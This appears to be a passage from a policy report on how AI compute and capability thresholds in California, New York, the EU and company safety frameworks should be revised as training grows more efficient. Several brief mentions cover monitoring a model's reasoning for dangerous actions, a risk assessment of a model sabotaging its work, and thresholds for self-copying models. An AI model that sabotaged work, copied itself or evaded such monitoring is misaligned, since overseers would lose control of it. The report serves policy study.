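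Their choice has some merit, because the definition decides which companies face penalties, and elected legislators are easier to hold to account for that than a prosecutor who also enforces the law. But the change separated the job of finding that a number is out of date from the power to correct it. Britain's Committee on Climate Change was also only an adviser, but ministers who departed from its advice had to publish their reasons. Section 22757.14 doesn't require California's legislators to reply to the advice they receive.

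When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that any effective framework must keep pace with the technology, and that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The expert group he then appointed recommended ways to update the numbers and, if necessary, to replace compute with a different measure. In its analysis, the committee expects the department to be able to recommend such a replacement. The statute makes this a little harder than the analysis suggests, because the department must favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria, while a test of dangerous abilities does badly on the second because it needs a finished model.

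### New York's new office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of it with California's approach, and she signed the final version in March 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file details of their ownership and help pay for the law's administration.

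A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act and, unlike California's Department of Technology, can make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this as a power to implement the Act, for example by requiring further reports from developers. The office probably can't use that power to change the 10^26 threshold, which is part of the Act's own definition of a frontier model. From January 2028, the office must report to the governor and the legislature on safety incidents and include any changes it recommends to the Act. These reports could lead to a revision of the threshold, but the office isn't required to review it.

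The office was still unnamed when Davis Polk, another law firm, described the final Act and advised companies to watch for the office's rules. It is unclear whether the office has issued any since. Any rules it proposes must go through public notice and comment.

### Being at the frontier and being dangerous

California's department must recommend definitions so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A model is at the frontier if few others are more advanced, whatever it can do. Catastrophic risk depends on what a model can do, who can use it and how well people can defend themselves, and these don't change when a rival builds a better model.

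A threshold meant to cover frontier models can end up far from one meant to cover models with a dangerous ability. As a rough example, suppose that a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 is at the frontier and can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The committee's analysis cites a projection that the largest training runs will grow about a hundredfold between 2026 and 2030, which would take them to 10^28 operations. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, training a model with the same weapons ability in 2030 will take only about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A department could then reasonably propose a threshold close to 10^28 if it wanted to cover frontier models, but it would propose one about 8,000 times lower if it wanted to cover models able to help with the weapon. Better defences might have made the ability less dangerous by then, but the department would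 have to investigate that separately, because ranking models wouldn't show it.

The frontier test suits a law whose main purpose is early warning. New dangers usually appear first in the leading models, which nobody has had time to study, and by the time smaller developers catch up, testers know what to look for. The test also limits the burden to a few rich companies. But the danger remains even when testers understand it. Once a dozen smaller developers can build a model with the same ability, more people can misuse it, and if the threshold had risen with the frontier, those developers wouldn't have to report incidents to California.

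The department has some room to interpret its task more broadly. The statute also requires it to consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes, and according to the committee's analysis, more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold on that basis, but it would then have to explain why models well behind the leaders belong in a definition that the statute reserves for the frontier.

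The EU's criterion is similarly ambiguous. Updating the 10^25 threshold to reflect the "state of the art" seems to depend on how models rank against each other, and so does the recital's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But the same recital says that thresholds should be strong predictors of systemic risk. If the leading models pull further ahead while older capabilities take less compute to reach, these two criteria will lead to different thresholds, and the Act doesn't say which criterion the Commission should follow.

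## Should a compute threshold go down or up as AI improves?

As AI improves, a compute threshold should go down if it is meant to track a dangerous ability, and up if it is meant to track the leading models. The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and most of the governments and experts pressing the European Commission to change it want it raised.

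### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

A compute threshold has to come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues in a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. It is harder to say how far. The often-cited estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found a halving every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.

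Researchers have since tried other methods, and most of their estimates are higher. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a weighted average of such lines shows the compute needed falling 60-fold each year, or halving every two months. But each line rests on a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, Anson Ho points out that this pair alone would imply a 244-million-fold (5^12) fall each year.

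*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model instead. It combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. On that scale, models built to the same recipe gained 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better methods added another 0.297 points a year at the frontier with compute held constant. Gaining those points from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so better methods cut the compute needed for the same score about sixfold a year. The weak point is the 0.168, an average over just three families of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, the families imply yearly falls of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold.

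A third approach uses the price of running a model rather than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusted the falling prices of open models for cheaper chips and attributed the remaining threefold yearly improvement to algorithms.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | What took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study of language models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
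| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10^22 |
| MIRI's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Epoch AI's tenfold guess is probably the best, because it draws on the other estimates and tries to include post-training, which most of them largely miss. At that rate, a training run that would have taken one A100 chip a thousand years in 2023 would now take the same chip about a year. But Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the uncertainty compounds over three years. The two ends of his 80 per cent interval give thresholds of 1.3 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^19 operations, a factor of about 16,000 apart. By comparison, the IPCC's whole range for climate sensitivity put the ceiling for 2 °C between 378 and 701 ppm, less than a factor of two. A regulator who wants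 the threshold to track a dangerous ability can be fairly sure that it should fall, but not by how much.

The fastest rates of algorithmic progress are unlikely to hold for small amounts of compute. If they did, at 50-fold a year, one A100 chip could now do in three days what took 10^25 operations in 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with recent innovations removed one at a time, and found that the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Allowing for others reported in the literature, they put the total gain at small scale below 100-fold for 2012 to 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute.

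If later innovations behave the same way, each will save less compute as the amount needed for an ability shrinks, so a threshold that follows the ability should fall more slowly over time. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and that the conclusions depend on extrapolating to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress.

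The difficulty of enforcement also limits how low a threshold can go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that as training gets more efficient, inspectors have to watch more computers to catch models with the same ability. *The Closing Window* predicts that if this continues, compute rules will eventually become unworkable, for example if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

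### Are the covered models harmless?

Heim and Koessler don't think it's obvious which way a compute threshold should move. They say it could be raised if the models it covers prove harmless or if defences improve. They also argue for raising it because, as training gets cheaper, developers with fewer resources cross a fixed threshold, which burdens smaller firms and gives the regulator more firms to supervise.

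The argument from harmlessness needs care, because models trained with just over 10^25 operations become more capable each year. GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations, has been in public use since March 2023, and one could argue that its abilities have proved tolerable. But even at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations today has abilities that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023, five times the largest training run of that year. Experience with GPT-4 is a reason to stop worrying about its abilities, which now take far less than 10^25 operations, but it doesn't justify exempting new models between 10^25 and 10^26. Anyone who wants to exempt those models has to show, from tests of recent models or of society's defences, that abilities beyond anything available in 2023 are also safe.

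### How many models the thresholds will cover

The argument from cost depends on how many models a threshold would cover, which Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They expected the total compute used by AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 6.3-fold from past training runs and 3.4-fold from a forecast of chip supply, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

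Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, measuring size as a fraction of the year's largest run. Between 2017 and 2023, models ten times larger received between 8 and 13 times as much compute in total. In 2023, for instance, about 90 per cent of the compute went to models within a factor of ten of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest. Counting the models in the resulting distribution gave these forecasts:

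| Models | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The first two counts accelerate while the last stays flat because of how the method allocates compute across model sizes. If each tenfold band of sizes gets about ten times the total compute of the band below it, every band contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. A threshold tied to the largest run always covers one band, but a fixed threshold covers another band each time the largest run grows tenfold, and its count still includes models from earlier years.

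Kumar and Manning warn against reading the forecast as the number of models the EU will regulate. It includes models released only in China, for example, and possibly video generators that the Act may not treat as general-purpose. It leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and take on duties of their own. The underlying database also covers only notable models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

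Epoch AI's latest online count lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

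The EU has few staff to oversee these models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. With 165 models above the threshold, each staff member would oversee between four and five. With 15 new models a year, there would be more than two staff for each new model.

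### The European debate over 10^25

Critics questioned the EU's compute threshold before any duties under it applied. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* reported doubts that pre-training compute was still the best measure of capability, and listed alternatives that included rules based on qualitative criteria or on developers. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would include less capable models than the law was meant to cover, and proposed letting developers use capability tests instead.

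In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the risk sections of the EU's code of practice called for a higher compute threshold, as industry had, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They also wanted regular reviews of the code and many more staff for the Commission's AI Office. Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

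These groups had different reasons for agreeing. France and Germany wanted to spare companies. The experts asked for more staff along with a higher threshold, which suggests they worried that the AI Office would have to spread its attention too thinly.

The Commission has been slow to respond. LexisNexis reported that the internal note listing a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 moved the criteria for systemic risk to a lower-priority list. In April, when the Commission had not promised an update, Bertuzzi wrote that tens more models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. The Commission appears to have made no decision since. Even if it adopted a new number this month, Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, so the threshold will probably remain at 10^25 until at least March 2027.

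Raising the EU's threshold to the proposed 10^26 operations would roughly restore its original ratio to the largest training run. When negotiators agreed the Act, the largest run, Gemini Ultra's, used five times the threshold. The largest publicly known run is now Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the proposed threshold.

### Why the pressure is the opposite of the climate case

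In the climate case, better evidence led to a lower ceiling, and the main reason to resist was the cost of cutting emissions. Companies have the same interest in a looser limit on AI, but many safety experts also want the compute threshold to go up.

One reason is that a lower AI threshold, unlike a lower ceiling on carbon dioxide, gives regulators more models to examine. The same 36 people then have less time for the most capable ones. A threshold that is too low can therefore reduce safety as well as waste money.

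The other reason is that climate policy had no equivalent of the AI frontier to follow. A comparable climate rule would apply to the ten largest emitters, however much they emitted. A regulator could use it to decide whom to inspect first, but not to work out how much carbon dioxide was compatible with 2 °C. Many people want an AI threshold to identify the leading developers, whose compute use has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold to tenfold a year, on the central estimates for language models. The ratio between a threshold that follows the frontier and one that follows a dangerous ability therefore grows roughly 15- to 50-fold every year.

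Leaving the threshold at 10^25 therefore makes it both too strict and too lax over time, and no single number can fix both problems. Each year it covers models further behind the leaders, which is why companies complain that it has become too strict. It also misses more models with any given dangerous ability.

### Four ways to set the threshold

Three imaginary models from December 2026 make the alternatives easier to compare. The first is a leading model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. The second was trained by a small firm with 10^23 operations, but better methods gave it a dangerous ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023. This implies a 4.6-fold yearly improvement, which is well within the estimates. The third took 3 × 10^25 operations but is harmless.

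| Rule | Covers the leading model? | Covers the small firm's model? | Covers the harmless model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that falls with the compute needed for a fixed ability | Yes | No at threefold a year, yes at tenfold | Yes |
| Threshold a factor of ten below the largest known run | Yes | No | No |
| 10^25, with exceptions in both directions | Yes | Only if the Commission finds out about it | Yes, unless the developer proves its case |
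| Developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, if the developer is large | No | Depends on the developer |

**A falling threshold** is the only one of the four rules that can catch the small firm's model without a tip-off, but it needs a good estimate of efficiency. It would also cover many harmless models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations by May 2025, or nine for each of the Commission's evaluators. The EU couldn't assess that many in depth, but it could ask their developers to register them and run a short standard test for the ability in question, and reserve the full duties for models with worrying results. The threshold should also stop tracking an ability once society can defend against it, so someone would have to choose which abilities to track and when to drop them.

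**A frontier-relative threshold** keeps the workload steady, but it makes each developer's duties depend on its rivals. In early 2025, the largest run with a published estimate was still Gemini Ultra's, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 operations. When xAI released Grok-3 in February, which took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have risen ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. That would have exempted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, which took 3.4 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also released that month, would have been covered at 6.4 × 10^25, although Ho and colleagues rate Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the more capable of the two when it has time to reason.

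The rule could instead rank models by training compute. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a public database, defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten when it came out, so a single enormous run would displace only one other model. But a developer would still need to know its rivals' figures to tell whether the law applied. Many companies keep their figures secret, and even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three. A regulator that collected the true figures could announce a cutoff once a year, which would give developers some warning.

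The EU now has **a fixed number with exceptions**. Developers know in advance whether they are above the threshold, but each exception takes work. As training gets more efficient and the leaders pull further ahead, more developers will have good grounds to contest their classification, and a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the threshold. A fixed line also creates odd incentives for developers close to it. The industry paper warned that a firm might avoid making small safety improvements to a model just under 10^25, because the extra training would push it over. Its authors had an interest in looser rules, but any rule that counts all the compute ever used on a model has this problem.

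**Rules based on the developer** would apply to everything a company builds, regardless of how much compute each model used. Only twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Such rules would cover a large company's distilled models, and those that owe their abilities to better methods, even when they fall below a compute threshold. They would also let a regulator examine how a company makes safety decisions, which doesn't change much from one model to the next.

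The weakness is that a company's size is even less directly related to the harm than training compute is. A well-funded start-up can train a leading model before it earns anything. The Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list of 33, yet it came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within a few months with less training compute. California and New York partly avoid this problem by applying some duties to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and further duties to those with high revenue.

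Two thresholds would work best. The higher one would impose full duties on models near the frontier, and the Commission could raise it as the leading models advanced. The other would be much lower and require only registration and a short test, and it would fall as dangerous abilities took less compute. Raising the current threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 without adding the lower one would free the Commission's staff to study the leading models, but it would also exempt new models more capable than any that existed when the Act was agreed.

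## Do capability thresholds need regular revision too?

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold doesn't go out of date when training gets more efficient. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it has crossed the threshold whether it took 10^26 operations to train or 10^22. Yet Anthropic has revised its policy on capability thresholds eight times since September 2023, while the EU has never changed its compute threshold of 10^25 operations. A capability threshold has several parts besides the ability it names, and each can go out of date separately.

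### Inside a biological weapons threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. To apply this threshold, the company has to assume a threat, test models for the ability, decide what result counts as crossing it, and add safeguards.

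The threat here is a small group that wants a known weapon and lacks the skill to make it. "Help" also has to be measured against a baseline. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. For a separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The baseline should stay fixed, because a tester who compared each new model with the last might never see a large difference. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by 4 percentage points, the total increase would be 20 points, but the tester would see only 4 at a time.

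The most direct test is an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes trials in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare the two groups' success rates. These trials need many participants unless the model makes a large difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. They would need about 20 in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

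Developers therefore also use quicker tests, but these stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company also supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

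A test can also miss abilities that a model already has. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. But an attacker can use those techniques, and any invented after the test, so a result can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. Anthropic's original policy allowed for this with a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise margin.

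Even a perfect trial wouldn't settle how much help is "significant". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability thresholds can contain a hidden decision about how much risk to tolerate. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. On average, that means one extra success per decade if ten groups try each year, but ten extra successes a year if a thousand try. The carbon budgets of 2009 came with a stated risk of failure, but Anthropic's threshold has no such figure, so the tolerated risk can change while the wording stays the same.

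The safeguards for this threshold include filters that screen questions and answers, checks on users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic promises to keep them at least as strong as they are now but doesn't guarantee that they will always be enough, because attackers keep adapting.

### What the companies have changed

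Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all changed both their thresholds and their promised responses. The table lists the main changes. "Looser" means that a model is less likely to cross the threshold, or that the company has to do less when one does.

| Date and company | Change | What moved | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | Threshold, looser | That level of ability didn't need the stronger safeguards |
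| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of three | Test, looser | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025, Anthropic | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Threshold, tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion removed | Threshold, looser | It didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm |
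| April 2025, OpenAI | "High risk" models may be released | Response, looser | Safeguards can reduce the risk enough |
| May 2025, Anthropic | No required defence against theft by sophisticated insiders | Response, looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users was the larger danger |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added | Threshold, tighter | The company's research on how AI manipulates people |
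| February 2026, Anthropic | Promise to pause alone dropped | Response, looser | Competition, unclear tests and unachievable safeguards |
| April 2026, Google DeepMind | Lower thresholds added for less extreme harm | Threshold, tighter | To spot risks sooner |
| April 2026, Google DeepMind | Stronger protection against theft | Response, tighter | Insiders and well-funded criminals |
| May 2026, Anthropic | Novel weapons threshold rewritten | Threshold, mixed | To match the threat better |
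| July 2026, Anthropic | AI research threshold narrowed | Threshold, looser | Only accelerating progress suggests that AI is rapidly improving itself |

The companies sometimes moved in opposite directions on the same question. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and argued that the need for society to respond to AI persuasion didn't excuse the company from acting too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described Google DeepMind's addition as building on its own research. Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders eleven months before Google DeepMind added measures against insiders. The companies had access to much the same public evidence, so they probably judged differently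 which threats matter.

A revision can also loosen a capability threshold in one respect and tighten it in another, whereas a compute threshold can only go up or down. In March 2025 Anthropic's threshold for advanced weapons work concerned models that would substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. The version in force since May 2026 concerns models that could replace the help of a world-leading specialist for a team with millions of dollars and recently trained scientists. There might be only hundreds of such specialists. The new threshold therefore covers smaller attackers but requires a more advanced ability.

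The most frequently rewritten threshold is Anthropic's for AI that automates AI research. In the current version, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also crosses it if automation is a plausible cause. If normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute each year, doubling its speed means an 81-fold increase. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the speed of progress, because readers could take an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

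Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for some revision. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability thresholds, to warn that a model might cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may adjust the alert thresholds or test more often. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the dangerous capability, the company may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

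The new lower biological threshold concerns "significant" harm and the higher one "severe" harm, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain how the two differ in practice, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The staff member still regards the update as an improvement because it makes the company act earlier.

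### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If it couldn't put those measures in place in time, it would have to pause, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with plans for its own safeguards and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

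Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops, less careful ones carry on, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

It also gave reasons from experience. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

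Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it.

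GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will now weaken their own commitments. It still says that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company can't fulfil.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause aren't equally good. Unclear tests explain why it struggled to convince others, but they are a weak reason to drop the promise, since the company had responded to unclear results by adding safeguards anyway. Unachievable security requirements are a more serious problem, because a company that can't meet them alone would have to stop indefinitely. The argument about competitors may be correct for one company, but every company can make it, and none would pause if they all did.

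Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let rivals affect their responses. After OpenAI's 2025 revision, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, since its model adds less danger if a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. These rules have the same problem as a frontier-relative compute threshold. The amount of risk a company accepts can rise as its competitors become less careful, even though the definition of the dangerous ability doesn't change.

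### When a model crossed OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches "High" before deploying it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached it less than a year and a half later.

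On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning for dangerous actions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company's first model at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

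The threshold worked in one respect, because it made OpenAI act before the company was certain. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and in that time OpenAI had to gather more evidence, strengthen its safeguards and decide whether they were good enough. It didn't need to revise its definition of the ability, but its security controls weren't ready for a model that met that definition.

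If a company acts whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold. Anthropic did this too in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI research threshold, but found this increasingly hard to show with confidence, and still published an assessment of the risk that the model might sabotage its work. As tests become less able to prove that a model is safe, a company that follows this practice will add safeguards earlier, even if nobody changes the threshold.

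### What the law requires companies to review

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must assess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. Google DeepMind's own framework has almost the same rule. The assessment covers whether the framework is suitable and whether the company has followed it, so it can lead to changes in the thresholds, the tests or the safeguards.

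California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. These duties are separate from the state's annual report on the law's compute definition. Both the code and SB 53 allow a company to loosen a threshold as well as tighten it.

Annual review is slow for this industry. Google DeepMind has published new versions of its framework about every eight months, and Anthropic has issued five in 2026. The legal minimum will matter more for a company that would not otherwise revise its framework.

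The review may also miss the thresholds that get the most public attention. Anthropic and OpenAI have written documents separate from their main safety frameworks to meet their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) describes its document as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. A yearly review of the legal document may not cover those extra practices. Google DeepMind uses a single framework as both its main safety framework and its legal document, which makes this gap less likely.

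The EU code also requires developers to divide each serious risk into tiers, often based on capability, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. In March 2026, the companies that signed the code discussed how to do this. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission was also considering combined industry-wide forecasts that would account for compute, algorithmic efficiency and data supply.

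A forecast gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, and OpenAI had little such time with Astra. But forecasts can change quickly. Suppose a company's next hacking tier starts at tasks four times as long as its best model can complete, which is two doublings away. At the AI Security Institute's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling, the company would have 16 months to prepare. At the institute's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, it would have a little over nine. A company that made its forecast in November and waited a year to update it could reach the tier before its safeguards were ready.

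Forecasts also depend on the tiers being right. A company can predict when a model will reach a level it has already defined, but it can't use the same method to find a threat it hasn't thought of. Reviewers therefore have to check the list of threats as well as the forecast dates.

### Does being closer to the harm make a threshold last longer?

When a danger is well understood, its definition in a capability threshold seems to need less revision than a compute threshold, because it does not depend on the unreliable link between training compute and what a model can do. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum gave an example of a weapons threshold based on helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic's threshold of July 2026 describes nearly the same ability. Over those fifteen months, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about 18-fold, using Epoch AI's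 best guess of a tenfold fall each year.

The AI research threshold is also stated in terms of what AI can do, yet Anthropic had to rewrite it twice in four months. People have long experience with biological weapons and know fairly well what a novice would need to make one. Nobody has seen AI research accelerate out of control, so Anthropic is still working out what the first signs would be. How long a definition lasts seems to depend more on how well people understand the danger than on how close the threshold is to that danger.

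Capability tests go out of date much faster than methods of measuring compute. Regulators can count operations the same way for years, although they have to decide which operations to include. A biology test may become useless as soon as models pass it, and a better one may take longer to run than developers take to release the next model. If regulators replaced a compute threshold with a capability threshold, they wouldn't have to change the threshold as often, but they would have to change the tests more often.

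Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a change in a capability threshold than a change in a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Since 2024 Anthropic has required a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of results on tests chosen in advance. The company argues that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. That is reasonable, but it lets a company accept weaker evidence of safety without changing the threshold's wording. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, which help outsiders check its reasoning, though it requires an outside review only in limited circumstances.

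The definition of a dangerous ability is like the EU's 2 °C limit, which outlasted the 550 ppm ceiling. The tests for that ability are more like the ceiling, so a capability threshold needs review at least as often as a compute threshold. But reviewers can usually keep the definition and spend their time on the tests and safeguards.

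## Should reviews follow a calendar, an event or a formula?

Compute thresholds and the tests behind capability thresholds both go out of date, so the people who write them must also decide when they should be reviewed. Officials can re-examine a threshold by a set date (scheduled review) or after an event specified in advance, such as an accident, a worrying test result or a jump in algorithmic efficiency (event-driven review). A law can also contain a formula that changes the threshold automatically, as with Nardo's proposed cap on training runs, which would rise 58 per cent a year.

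### How far a threshold drifts between reviews

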